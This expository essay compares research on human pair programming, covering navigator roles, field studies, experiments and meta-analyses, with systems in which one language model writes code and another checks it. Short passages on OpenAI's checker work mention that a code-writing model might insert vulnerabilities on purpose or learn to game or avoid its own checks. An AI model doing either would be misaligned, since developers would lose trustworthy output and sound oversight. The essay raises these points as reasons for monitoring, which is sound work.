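# Driver and navigator: human pair programming as a template for pairing a checker model with a producer model

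## The two roles and the two-model arrangement modelled on them

In pair programming, two programmers share one computer and work on the same code at the same time. One of them, the driver, types. The other, the navigator, watches the code appear, questions it, looks for mistakes and thinks about what should come next. They swap roles often, every few minutes according to the glossary of the Agile Alliance, an association that promotes pair programming and related methods. Builders of AI systems have borrowed the idea. One language model (a program that generates text or code from written instructions) produces the work, and a second model, or a second run of the same one, checks it.

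### Two people at one machine

Programmers worked in pairs before anyone wrote rules for it. Larry Constantine, a consultant and columnist, described in 1992 a visit to Whitesmiths, a compiler company that closed in 1988, where two programmers sat at every terminal, one writing code and the other watching over the first one's shoulder. The practice became widely known through Extreme Programming, a development method that Kent Beck, Ward Cunningham and Ron Jeffries began developing in 1996. *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) describes the method as a dozen practices for small and midsize teams whose requirements are vague or keep changing. Teams write tests before code, deliver early and often, and merge everyone's work continuously. The method also requires pairs to write all production code, the code that customers will run.

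Part of the reason is that a partner helps maintain discipline. Writing tests first is tedious, and a programmer working alone may skip it on a bad day. Williams and Kessler (1999), in *All I Really Need to Know about Pair Programming*, cite Beck's argument that when one partner feels like dropping a practice, the other probably won't.

Chong and Hurlbutt's *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming* quotes at length Beck's account of the roles, which never uses the words "driver" and "navigator". In this account, the partner with the keyboard thinks about how best to write this particular piece of code. The other partner asks whether the whole approach will work, which test cases might still fail, and whether simplifying the system would make the problem disappear.

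In their book on pair programming, Laurie Williams and Robert Kessler later gave the most cited definition of the navigator's job, which is to look for tactical and strategic defects. Tactical defects are local slips, such as a typo, a syntax error or a call to the wrong method. A strategic defect is code that may run but won't do what it needs to do. In *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, Bryant, Romero and du Boulay call the two halves of this job the reviewer, who corrects the driver's typing, and the foreman, who oversees the program as a whole while the driver writes the code. Textbooks usually give the navigator both roles, though researchers who watched pairs at work have doubted that the partners divide the labour this way.

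Two other features of the textbook pair matter for the comparison with models. The driver is supposed to talk through the work, so the navigator hears the reasoning as well as seeing the code. If the driver goes quiet, the navigator should step in. The partners also own the result jointly, and Williams and Kessler rule out remarks like "that defect was yours."

### One model writes, another checks

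Pair programming was extended from two people to a person and a model, and then to two models. GitHub advertised Copilot, its code-writing assistant, as "your AI pair programmer", and Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023), in *Is AI the better programming partner?*, discuss the suggestion that such a tool could be the driver while the human navigates. Replacing the human with a second model gives a producer, which writes, and a checker, which examines what the producer wrote.

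Suppose a shop wants a function that returns the average value of a customer's orders, leaving out refunded orders and returning zero if nothing is left. The producer writes:

```
def average_order(orders):
    return sum(o.amount for o in orders) / len(orders)
```

The checker receives the request and the draft, and returns three comments. The function crashes for a customer with no orders, because it divides by zero. It counts refunded orders, which the request excluded. It also doesn't account for orders in different currencies. The producer then revises the function to drop refunded orders first and return zero if no orders remain. The crash is close to a tactical defect in Williams and Kessler's sense, and counting refunded orders is a strategic one, since the code computes the wrong quantity. If the shop sells in only one currency, the comment about currencies is a false alarm, and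 a producer that acts on it will add unnecessary code.

Real systems differ in what the checker is and what it sees. Same-model review uses another run of the producer's model, while cross-model review uses a different model. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, recommends reviewing in a fresh session, outside the conversation that produced the work. According to the guide, a model reviewing inside that conversation would be biased toward code it had just written. In a fresh session, the checker sees the changed code and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning behind the change. This reverses the rule that human pairs think aloud. Some checkers can also run the code or its tests, which gives them external evidence, meaning information that comes from neither model.

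The timing also differs, because a navigator sees each line as the driver types it, whereas the checker in most of these systems gets a finished draft. That makes the arrangement a good deal like ordinary code review, and "pair" describes some two-model systems only loosely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) explains that in code review an author submits a set of changes called a pull request, colleagues comment on particular lines, and the author revises until the colleagues accept or reject it.

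People want such systems because models write more than humans can read. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at the company rose by 51% in a year and the number of lines per change more than doubled. Multiplied together, these figures suggest roughly three times as much new code per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

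Many organizations already use models to check code. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey.

Safety is a motive for using a checker, as well as volume. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write that developers cannot assume a code-writing system is correct or even trustworthy, and that it might introduce a vulnerability by accident or on purpose. They treat the checker as one safety layer among several.

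How much a second model adds is in dispute. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) questions how much independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it, since the two may share their errors. But it also acknowledges that requiring a person to read every line would limit output to human speed. Practice also varies widely, and Newman and colleagues cite both a company, StrongDM, that forbids human review of its code and guidelines from the Debian software project that require human review of every pull request.

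### What the comparison claims

Calling the checker a navigator carries over at least six claims about human pairs. They are easy to confuse with one another, but any of them could be true while the others are false.

On the most literal account of the navigator's role, the navigator reviews continuously. Cockburn and Williams base an economic argument on this in *The Costs and Benefits of Pair Programming*. A formal inspection finds defects later, in a meeting that many programmers dislike and avoid. A pair finds them within minutes, when fixing them costs almost nothing. An observer can test whether navigators review continuously by watching pairs work and counting how often the navigator corrects what the driver has just typed.

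Another idea is that the partners think at different levels. James Shore's *The Art of Agile Development* presents this as the main advantage: the driver can forget the big picture for a while, and the details of the code don't distract the navigator. If that is right, transcripts should show navigators talking about design and purpose while drivers talk about variables and syntax. A passage in the instructions defines a model's role, so an experimenter can change the passage and see whether the output improves.

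Managers care most about whether a pair makes fewer errors than one person, but showing that it does wouldn't explain why. Williams and colleagues suggest that people concentrate harder when a partner is waiting for them. Bryant and colleagues suggest that explaining a problem aloud helps the person who explains it, and some programmers report getting this benefit from a cardboard cut-out. Neither mechanism requires the navigator to catch errors, and it isn't obvious that either carries over to a pair of models. Because a pair uses two people's working hours, it should be compared with one person given extra time. Similarly, a producer and checker should be compared with a single model given the same computing budget as the two combined.

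Two-model designs depend most heavily on the claim that the second partner sees what the first one misses. Williams and colleagues quote Gerald Weinberg's classic statement of it, that programmers overlook glaring errors in their own work "that anyone else can see in an instant." Psychologists would attribute some of this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. But the second partner has to miss different things from the first. Two people have different histories, whereas OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are, according to Trębacz and colleagues, the same underlying model with different tasks.

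Advocates also say that pairing raises confidence. One programmer told Cockburn and Williams that it was "psychologically soothing" to know a trusted partner was reviewing everything. A survey can measure that feeling or the related concept of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a given kind of task, but neither measures the quality of the code. In a two-model system, the confidence of the people who rely on the output is what matters, and Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

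Finally, the textbooks assume that both partners want the work to be right. Williams and Kessler ask for a single purpose, no competition and trust in the other's judgement. Most writing on human pairs reasonably takes this for granted, since colleagues rarely sabotage each other's software. With models, it is an open question whether training has given both of them this aim. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that their model is learning to game or avoid its own checks.

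### Counting catches and mistakes

Suppose a producer writes 100 functions, of which 70 are correct and 30 contain one error each. A checker examines them all and reports the error in 18 of the incorrect functions, but it also reports errors in 7 of the correct ones. The producer's revisions then fix 12 of the incorrect functions and break 3 of the correct ones.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
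|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of actual errors that the checker reports | 18 of 30, or 60% |
| False alarm | A report of an error where there is none | 7 |
| Fix | A wrong draft that review makes right | 12 |
| Regression | A right draft that review makes wrong | 3 |
| Pass rate | Share of programs that pass their tests | 70% before review, 79% after |

The new pass rate is the old one plus the fixes minus the regressions, or 70 + 12 − 3 = 79. In six cases, the checker correctly warned of an error but the producer failed to fix it. The pass rate also depends on the tests, which may miss errors. Some studies count the share of test cases passed instead of the share of programs that pass every test. A program that passes nine tests out of ten scores 90% on the first measure but counts as a failure on the second.

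A false alarm rate should state its denominator, because the seven false alarms in the example are 10% of the right drafts but 28% of the checker's 25 reports. Papers on models usually give the share of reports that are correct, here 72%, and call it precision. They call the catch rate recall. A checker can reach a 100% catch rate by objecting to everything, so neither number means much alone. Anthropic's guide warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

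Trębacz and colleagues weigh the two against each other with a formula for the expected value of a comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verifying − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, verifying any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. At 72% precision, the average comment saves 43.2 − 10 − 5.6, or about 28 minutes. At 30% precision, it wastes six minutes. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for this reason, believing that developers will stop using a checker that raises too many false alarms.

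### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Field observation shows what pairs do in their ordinary work, including things textbooks don't mention, but not what the same two people would have produced separately. An experiment can show that, at least roughly, if participants are randomly assigned to work in pairs or alone. When participants choose for themselves, the better programmers may choose to pair, and Bryant and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known student experiment. Many experiments also use students on short exercises; the Agile Alliance counts 14 out of 18 in one meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Surveys work well for learning about confidence and enjoyment but poorly for learning about errors, since people can't report errors they never noticed.

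If researchers know how much two models' failures overlap, they can use probability theory to calculate how many errors both will miss. They can measure the overlap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, though these tasks may be tidier than real work. Researchers can also run exactly the same draft with a checker, without one, or with a different one, an advantage that no study of people can match. To know the true number of errors, they often plant them, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

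Deployment records come from real code written under real deadlines. They show how often developers change something after a comment and how often a change later causes problems. But a developer may follow a mistaken comment, and an error that both models missed is recorded only if it breaks something or a person finds it.

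## Field studies: what navigators actually do

Bryant and colleagues analysed what pairs say to each other to test whether working navigators act as reviewers and foremen. They expected a reviewer to talk about spelling and syntax more than the driver does, and not to save corrections for a later turn at the keyboard. They expected a foreman to talk more about the overall structure of the program and the business problem behind it.

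### Twenty-four hours of conversation

The researchers spent a week at each of four companies (two in banking, one in entertainment and one in mobile communications) and recorded programmers doing their normal work. They analyzed 24 one-hour sessions by 18 different pairs. Every programmer had paired commercially for at least six months. The transcripts contained 14,886 sentences, or about 620 per session.

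Each sentence received one code for its level of abstraction, meaning roughly how far its subject is from the characters on the screen. For the shop's order-averaging function, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the sentence is about | What a programmer might say |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Spelling and grammar of the code | "You need a colon there." |
| Detail | A particular variable or operation | "Divide by the number of orders we kept." |
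| Block | A larger piece of the program, or its tests | "The refund tests could share one setup." |
| Bridge | A link between the code and the world | "If she returned everything, this list is empty." |
| Real world | Customers and their business | "People often send back half an order." |

A sixth code, "vague", took in everything else.

Bryant and colleagues' data supported neither prediction. Pairs made about 14 remarks an hour on syntax and spelling, roughly 2% of what they said. Navigators made 53% of those remarks and drivers 47%, and in one session nobody mentioned syntax. Navigators also didn't talk at a higher level than drivers. Both talked most about blocks of the program, and the study found no statistically significant effect of role on how much a person said at any level.

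The 2% figure for syntax is strong evidence against the idea that navigators constantly correct the driver's typing, especially since it also includes dictation, such as a navigator telling the driver to type a row of dots. It is weaker evidence about errors in general, because the researchers coded what pairs talked about and did not count the errors navigators caught. Williams and Kessler class a call to the wrong method as a tactical defect, but a navigator who pointed one out would be speaking at the detail level, not the syntax level. A warning that the code still counts refunds would probably belong to the bridge level. A navigator could therefore have caught a serious logical error every ten minutes without adding to the 2%.

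The vague category is also large, at 57% of all sentences. Bryant and colleagues re-examined four randomly chosen sessions to see what it contained. In that sample, 78% of the vague sentences had nothing to do with any level of the code, like "I'm completely lost" or a question about the Christmas party. The other 22% concerned the work, but a reader of the transcript couldn't tell which part. For example, "That's going to work" might refer to a comma or to a whole subsystem. If the sample is typical, pairs said close to 80 of these ambiguous sentences about the work an hour, more than five times the number of syntax remarks, and some may well have been reviews. Even so, dropping every vague sentence from the total raises the syntax share only to about 5%.

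Coding the rest took judgement too. A second coder coded four sessions without seeing the first coder's decisions, and the two agreed on 77% of the sentences. Kappa was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A deeper problem is that the analysis uses talk as a proxy for thought. A navigator can worry about the design while answering a question about a variable, and one who reads every line carefully but finds nothing wrong may say nothing. Conversation also pulls people onto the same subject, and Bryant and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that two people can't converse at different levels for long. They could film at only one company and had no screen recordings, so most of the pointing and nodding went unrecorded.

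They propose the tag team in place of the reviewer and the foreman. Both partners do the same kind of thinking, and one has the extra burden of typing until the other takes over. In a related analysis, the same researchers had found that both partners contributed information to more than 80% of the subtasks in a session, so the partners weren't splitting up the job. Swaps were frequent and needed little explanation, which suggests that the navigator had been following closely. Talking about blocks of code may make this possible, since a partner can learn where things stand from a phrase like "the error handling" without going through every line. This is still a hypothesis, and Extreme Programming's mix of design and coding might alone produce a lot of talk at this middle level.

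### Keyboards and expertise

Chong and Hurlbutt reached much the same conclusion by sitting behind pairs and taking notes. They visited two start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area every week for four months in 2005 and observed for about 40 hours in total. They found no consistent division of labour apart from the typing. They also noticed who moved a conversation to a new level, which Bryant and colleagues hadn't analysed. When the partners had similar expertise, drivers raised strategic questions about as often as navigators did. In one session, a navigator suggested a neater way to write a line, and a little later the driver stopped and asked him how they should design the next method.

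When both partners knew exactly what to write, they behaved much like the textbook driver and navigator. The roles disappeared when the pair had to design something, debug, or make sense of existing code. The programmers still sincerely described their work in terms of the two roles, so asking people how they pair is a poor substitute for watching them. Salinger, Zieris and Prechelt (2013), in *Liberating Pair Programming Research from the Oppressive Driver/Observer Regime*, complain that most research also tacitly assumes the classical roles, even though earlier work had found some of the assumptions behind them to be false. No other model of the roles had caught on.

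Expertise affected how the pairs worked more than who had the keyboard did. On one of Chong and Hurlbutt's teams, a few senior developers knew the code far better than the others, and they ran their sessions whether or not they were typing. One senior programmer dictated the code almost keystroke by keystroke while a newer colleague typed and asked for small clarifications. The less expert partner has trouble judging the expert's arguments and may stop trying. On the other team, where expertise was more even, one developer said he became passive when he joined a task on its second or third day, because he didn't want to hold up his partner with questions.

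The expert's behaviour can make this worse. *A Grounded Theory on the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming* (Ververs, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious cycle in which one partner acts as the superior, the other becomes defensive, and their shared understanding and the code suffer. The study draws on 17 recorded sessions with 18 developers at five German companies, and on interviews with six developers elsewhere. In the session where the researchers first noticed the cycle, a back-end specialist kept giving a front-end colleague explanations he hadn't asked for. A researcher later overheard the two discussing this in the kitchen. The colleague complained about the lectures, though he admitted that many of them had helped. The specialist defended the explanations by saying that people don't always realize there is something they should be asking.

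A model won't hold back a question out of politeness, but a weak checker paired with a strong producer may still be unable to judge the producer's output. Telling the checker to be more assertive wouldn't fix that.

When the partners are equals, the driver has a small advantage. Partners usually tried to agree before acting, but in minor disputes the driver tended to get their way. In one debugging session, the navigator told the driver to skip ahead to the next breakpoint, and the driver mildly refused and kept stepping through the code line by line. Undoing an action usually takes more effort than accepting it. A producer that is free to decide which of a checker's comments to act on has the same advantage.

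The prospect of typing also keeps people alert. The more evenly matched team had two keyboards and two mice at every workstation, and Chong and Hurlbutt watched one pair swap control three times in two and a half minutes. When the team briefly tried one keyboard per pair, the partner without it seemed more easily distracted. One programmer joked that without a keyboard he just drank his coffee and left the work to his partner. Pairs on the other team always shared a single keyboard at one partner's desk and rarely swapped. One of these developers couldn't type on a colleague's machine because they used different text editors. Pairs on this team seemed to find it harder to stay engaged, though the gaps in expertise may have contributed as much as the single keyboard.

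Chong and Hurlbutt suspect that training people in the two roles hinders better habits. Their evidence is limited because they judged sessions by how engaged both partners were and didn't measure errors in the code. Both teams they studied also used Extreme Programming, as did the projects that Bryant and colleagues observed.

### Pairs looking for bugs

Navigators look busier in *Pair Collaboration in End-User Debugging*, by Chintakovid, Wiedenbeck and colleagues. The researchers gave six pairs of students with little or no programming experience 22 minutes to debug a spreadsheet that calculated course grades and contained five planted errors. One partner controlled the mouse while the other observed, and the researchers told them to switch halfway. Participants averaged 65 relevant remarks as observers and 45 as drivers. Observers were quicker to suggest a next step, and they were the ones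 who stopped to review the pair's overall progress, once or twice a session at most. One observer asked for a pencil and went through the cells systematically, noting which ones the pair had tested.

That is much closer to the textbook navigator. Bryant and colleagues point out that the participants were students, that spreadsheets pose different problems from object-oriented programs, and that debugging was only a small part of the work in their own sessions. The instructions may also have mattered, because the students had just learned the observer's role, whereas nobody assigned roles to the professionals. The drivers were also busy opening formulas, changing values and marking cells as correct. With six pairs and large differences between individuals, the gap in remarks could easily be smaller or larger in another group.

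Still, debugging seems a plausible reason for the difference. Debugging means finding what is wrong with something that already exists, so an active partner will naturally spend much of the time checking. A checker model that receives a finished draft has a similar task, so the students with the spreadsheet may be a better human comparison for it than professionals writing new code. However, the students were far from reliable. Four pairs fixed four of the five errors, one pair fixed one, and another fixed none. The last two pairs had spent their time trying out input values and changed only one formula each.

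*What use is a backseat driver?* (Jones and Fleming, 2013) reports on seven pairs of more advanced students working on a debugging task. The navigators contributed many ideas, and the pairs acted on the vast majority of them without discussion. Every pair also had moments when one partner taught the other something, often a feature of the programming tools. Interruptions almost never broke anyone's concentration. Jones's master's thesis on the study, also titled *What Use Is a Backseat Driver?* (2013), adds that the navigators rarely disengaged from the task.

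These navigators helped by proposing things to do rather than by objecting to what the driver had done. The quick acceptance could mean that the ideas were good, or that trying them took less effort than arguing. Either way, few ideas were debated first. A producer model that adopts a checker's suggestions this readily will get regressions whenever the suggestions are bad.

### Defects in finished software

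A navigator who catches few errors could still be useful if working in a pair leads the developers to make fewer. *Experiences of Using Pair Programming in an Agile Project*, by Vanhanen and Korpi, seems to describe such a case at a large telecommunications company in Finland. Four developers, including Korpi, built an internal reporting system and worked in pairs for 72% of their programming time. Partners talked continuously but swapped roles only two or three times a day. The developers said that the navigator seldom spotted a defect during coding. Yet the customer and users found only 17 defects across the system's six releases, the last of which had about 8,700 lines, and only five new ones appeared during a year and a half of production use.

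Vanhanen and Korpi suggest that the pairs prevented errors instead of catching them. Partners had talked through the design and written the tests together, so they had thought harder about the solution before writing the code. Navigators stopped the driver when they could no longer follow what was on the screen, so at least two people understood most of the code. They also noticed when the driver was about to skip a test or ignore the coding standard, which supports Beck's argument about discipline.

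The project had no solo programmers to compare with, so it can't confirm this explanation. The developers thought that writing tests first did more for quality than pairing did. The system was also small and simple, and the company had recruited people who were interested in agile methods. In the last iteration, pairing fell to 18% of programming time and the release had only two defects, but the iteration also added only about a third as many lines as the first, so the low defect count is weak evidence about the effect of pairing.

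A team that mixes paired and solo work allows a more direct comparison. In *Pair Programming and Software Defects*, Phaphoom, Sillitti and Succi (2011) used 14 months of data from 17 developers at a large Italian manufacturing company who paired for part of each day. Code that the developers changed in pairs had a lower defect rate than code they changed alone. From this, the researchers offer only the hypothesis that pairing reduces the number of new defects people introduce when they modify existing code. The reduction appeared perceptible but small across five scenarios in the team's work.

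According to Bryant and colleagues, a commercial project that Jensen described in 2003 had an error rate three orders of magnitude below that of similar projects. Pairing alone is unlikely to account for a thousandfold difference, since projects also differ in staff, difficulty, testing and how carefully people count defects.

Records like these can show that a team that pairs can ship code with few defects, even when its navigators say they rarely catch any. But using them to compare paired with solo work can produce bias in either direction. The Finnish developers paired on hard tasks and split up for easy ones. In a team like that, paired code could contain more defects than solo code even if pairing helps, because the paired tasks are harder. If the best programmers pair most, the bias favours pairing. Experiments have, on average, measured a small gain in quality from pairing.

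### What might help instead of constant review

If constant correction isn't what makes pairs useful, any benefit must come from another mechanism. Researchers have proposed several, and each would require something different of a pair of models. This matters to anyone who instructs two models to act as driver and navigator, since most professional pairs don't divide the work that way.

One benefit of pairing is that programmers explain problems aloud. Bryant and colleagues cite experiments by Chi and others in which people who explained material to themselves understood it better, and add that putting a problem into words may also free up working memory. A producer model could get the same benefit by writing out its reasoning without a second model. For this purpose, a checker would be worth adding only if its questions led the producer to a better explanation than it would have written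 anyway. An experimenter could test this by comparing a producer that answers a checker's questions with one that explains its work without a checker.

A partner may also reduce confirmation bias by noticing what the driver has filtered out. But a good navigator agrees to each step and so becomes committed to the driver's plan too. A checker in a fresh session has an advantage because it hasn't agreed to anything, but it can still share the producer's assumptions. If the shop's request doesn't mention delivery charges, two runs of the same model may both assume the charges belong in the average.

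In the tag-team account, pairing helps because a driver can hand over the keyboard when it becomes too much to think about the business problem, the project's standards, the existing code and the grammar of the language all at once. Models don't get tired of typing, so they would benefit only if the producer's work got worse as a task went on, perhaps because the conversation had grown too long for it to use well, and the second model started with less to keep track of. Even then, restarting the producer from a short summary might be enough, so an experiment should include that option.

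Being ready to swap roles keeps human navigators awake, which models don't need. It also forces navigators to understand the code well enough to continue it, rather than rely on a vague impression that it looks fine, and this could matter for models. An experimenter could stop a producer halfway through a program and have the checker finish it. The checker would need access to the files and, ideally, a record of what the producer had decided and why.

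But a fresh session leaves out that record. A partner who knows the whole history is better able to take over the work but less able to doubt it. Two people can manage some of both because their histories differ anyway. Two runs of one model can differ only by chance or because of what each is given. A designer could give one run the full history so that it can help with the work, and have another run review the result without that history.

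Vanhanen and Korpi's suggestion that pairs prevent errors would change two-model systems the most. The checker would have to join before any code is written, to question the design and help write the tests, because it can't prevent errors in a finished draft. The first draft would then contain fewer errors. The checker's catch rate might fall, since the remaining errors would tend to be harder to catch, and the system would look worse if it were judged by that rate.

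## Experiments with human pairs: errors avoided and what they cost

The Finnish developers could not be compared with anyone working alone. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving the same task to pairs and to individuals. Two early experiments greatly improved the reputation of pair programming, but larger and stricter ones since then have found smaller gains in quality and a much larger increase in effort. Only a few experiments compare pairing with reading a draft after its author has finished it, which is what most checker models do.

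### Two encouraging results

John Nosek of Temple University gave 15 professional programmers 45 minutes to write a program for a stock trading firm. The program had to analyze a database, write the errors it found to a file and report some of them to the system administrators. Five programmers worked alone and ten worked in pairs. The university's *Two Heads Are Better than One* (1997) quotes Nosek as saying that the pairs worked faster, wrote better programs and enjoyed the task more.

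It is less clear how much time the pairs saved. *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review* (Müller, 2005) reports that the individuals took just over 12 minutes longer, or 41%. That implies averages of about 30 minutes for a pair and 42 for an individual, so a pair used about 60 minutes of working time, some 42% more than one person. Williams and colleagues put this increase at 60%, which doesn't fit those times. The difference in completion time wasn't statistically significant, but the 45-minute limit may have hidden part of it, since many individuals must have come close to running out of time.

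Graders scored the programs on qualities such as readability, so the results aren't a count of errors. One pair's script was twice as efficient as scripts the organization had bought before, according to passages from Nosek's article that Klooster reproduces in *Acm On Collaborative Programming*. With only five pairs, one outstanding program can shift the average a lot.

Williams and colleagues ran a longer experiment at the University of Utah in 1999. Over six weeks, 41 final-year students completed four assignments, 13 working alone and 28 in pairs. A teaching assistant ran automated tests on the programs.

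| Assignment | Test cases passed, individuals | Test cases passed, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

On average, the individuals' programs failed 25% of the test cases, compared with 11% for the pairs' programs. The pairs used 60% more person-hours than the individuals on the first assignment. After partners got used to each other, the difference fell to as little as 15%, so a pair finished in a little over half the time an individual needed.

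The experiment's weak point is how the groups were chosen. On the first day, 35 of the 41 students said they would prefer to work with a partner. Everyone in the paired group had expressed an interest in pairing, but some students who also wanted a partner had to work alone. Williams and colleagues gave both groups the same mix of high, average and low grades, which largely answers the worry that the better programmers had chosen to pair. It doesn't balance motivation, because students who got the arrangement they wanted may have tried harder than students who didn't. The students also recorded their own hours. Some individuals never handed in a program, and the article doesn't explain whether a missing program counted as a zero.

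Müller raises a different objection, that the students decided for themselves when they had finished. Someone who stops testing early saves time and hands in a worse program, so the comparison mixes the effect of pairing with each person's patience for testing. Williams and colleagues argue that this makes pairing look more time-consuming than it is. They predict, but didn't test, that the individuals would have taken more time than the pairs if required to bring their programs up to the pairs' standard. Müller also cites an experiment by Nawrocki and Wojciechowski, in which 21 students worked through four assignments and the pairs were no faster than the students working alone.

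### A day with 295 consultants

For the largest experiment, Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (*Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, 2007) hired 295 professional Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for one day. Ninety-nine worked alone and the other 196 worked in 98 pairs. They all made the same changes to a program that runs a coffee machine, with each change building on the one before.

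*Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Arisholm, 2008) describes the program's two versions. In the simpler version, one component contains the price and recipe of every drink and the instructions for operating the dispensers. In the more complex version, many small components share this information. Each product stores its own price and recipe, and the recipe controls what the dispensers pour. Design experts prefer the second version, but a newcomer has to follow a request through several components to find out what happens.

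This table gives the difference between pairs and individuals:

| Group | Time to finish | Total working time | Share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Simpler version | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| More complex version | +6% | +112% | +48% |
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −8% |

Over the whole experiment, neither the 8% saving in time nor the 7% gain in correctness was statistically significant. The 84% increase in labour was significant, and it follows almost directly from the time figure, because two people who finish in 92% of an individual's time use 184% of the labour. A pair has to finish in half the time to use no more labour than one person.

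On the complex version, pairs' solutions were correct 48% more often than individuals' in relative terms, so if half of the individuals' solutions had been correct, about 74% of the pairs' would have been. Most of this gain came from the juniors, whose pairs were correct about two and a half times as often as juniors working alone. Senior pairs did no better than individual seniors. These subgroup comparisons rest on few people, since only 15 juniors worked alone on the complex version and there were 25 junior pairs across both versions.

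A plausible reason is that the partner helps with understanding the code. Arisholm explains that novices make sense of a program by tracing it step by step, which is harder when the work is spread over many components. Arisholm lists pair programming and thorough diagrams as ways to make such a complex design easier for them. If a diagram helps as much, paying a second programmer is an expensive alternative.

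The experiment has a weakness that its size conceals. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the program, but they didn't randomly assign them to work alone or in pairs. The individuals took part in 2001 and 2002 for an earlier study, and the pairs in 2004 and 2005. To make the two groups comparable, the researchers used an initial task that everyone had done. In simplified form, their model for completion time was:

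log(time) = β₀ + β₁ × log(time on the initial task) + β₂ × pair

Here "pair" is 1 for a pair and 0 for an individual. β₁ accounts for the tendency of people who were slow on the initial task to be slow later. β₂ is the remaining difference between a pair and an individual with the same initial time. The model corrects for the skill that the initial task measured, but not for other differences between consultants hired three years apart.

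The researchers judged correctness carefully, since two reviewers independently read more than a thousand solutions. They note that pairs might do better on larger tasks or after working together for longer. The Utah results support the second suggestion, because new pairs there also needed the most extra programmer time on their first assignment.

### Eighteen experiments together

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dyba and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of which used students. Overall, pairing led to a small improvement in quality, a medium-sized reduction in completion time and a medium-sized increase in total working time. All three effects were statistically significant.

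Meta-analyses express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary between participants, so that they can combine different kinds of results, such as test scores and graders' marks. An effect is usually called "small" if it is between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a randomly chosen pair would write a better program than a randomly chosen individual 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% if pairing made no difference.

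Hannay and colleagues found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish striking results but not disappointing ones. If that happened here, the real average is probably smaller. The results also differed between experiments by more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

Some of the variation seems to depend on the task. On simple tasks, pairs finished sooner but wrote noticeably worse programs. On complex tasks, they wrote better programs but needed considerably more working time. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect pairing to improve speed and quality at once. The coffee-machine experiment showed a very similar pattern, but three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis had also worked on that experiment, so the two are not entirely independent confirmations.

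Nobody has a strong explanation for why pairs do worse on simple tasks. Perhaps when both partners find the work easy, each assumes the other is paying attention. An experimenter could check this by recording whether navigators look at the screen less during easy changes.

### The better of two people

Comparing a pair with an average individual favours the pair even without collaboration, because any two people are likely to include one who is better than average. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people will score, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the weaker partner in every pair did nothing and let the stronger one work, the pairs would beat the individuals by more than the small effect that Hannay and colleagues found.

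That calculation is somewhat unfair to pairs, because the higher of two scores in a short experiment is partly luck, and a pair can't count on having the luck of whichever partner would have scored higher alone. Still, it shows why an experiment should compare a pair with two people who work separately.

*Are Two Heads Better than One for Software Development?* (Balijepally and colleagues, 2009) compared students working in pairs with students working alone in a laboratory. Afterwards, the researchers randomly grouped the individuals into "nominal pairs", two people who had never worked together, and identified the better and the weaker performer in each. Real pairs did better than the weaker performers and about as well as the better ones. There was no sign of what small-group researchers call an assembly bonus, where a group outperforms its best member working alone.

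This held for both simple and complex tasks, which conflicts with the pattern in the meta-analysis. However, all the tasks were suitable for entry-level programmers, so even the complex ones may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

A pair that matches the better of its two members is still useful, because nobody knows beforehand who will do better on a given task. Both people could instead write the whole program separately and keep the better version, but that also takes two people's time and, unlike pairing, requires someone to recognize which version is better. With models, a second version is easy to produce, and later experiments on model teams also compare the team with its best member.

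*Task Complexity And Effectiveness Of Pair Programming*, a University of Texas at Arlington dissertation with the same design, examines how well participants understood the problem. The stronger partner in a pair understood it better than the weaker performer in a nominal pair, but only about as well as the better performer. So the dissertation does not support the idea that explaining to a partner deepens the stronger programmer's understanding, at least on tasks this short.

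In Balijepally and colleagues' experiment, pairs were more satisfied than both the better and the weaker performers among people who worked alone. They were more confident in their work than the weaker performers, but no more confident than the better ones. Their programs were also about as good as the better performers', so there is no sign here that having a partner made people overconfident.

### Pairing against a later review

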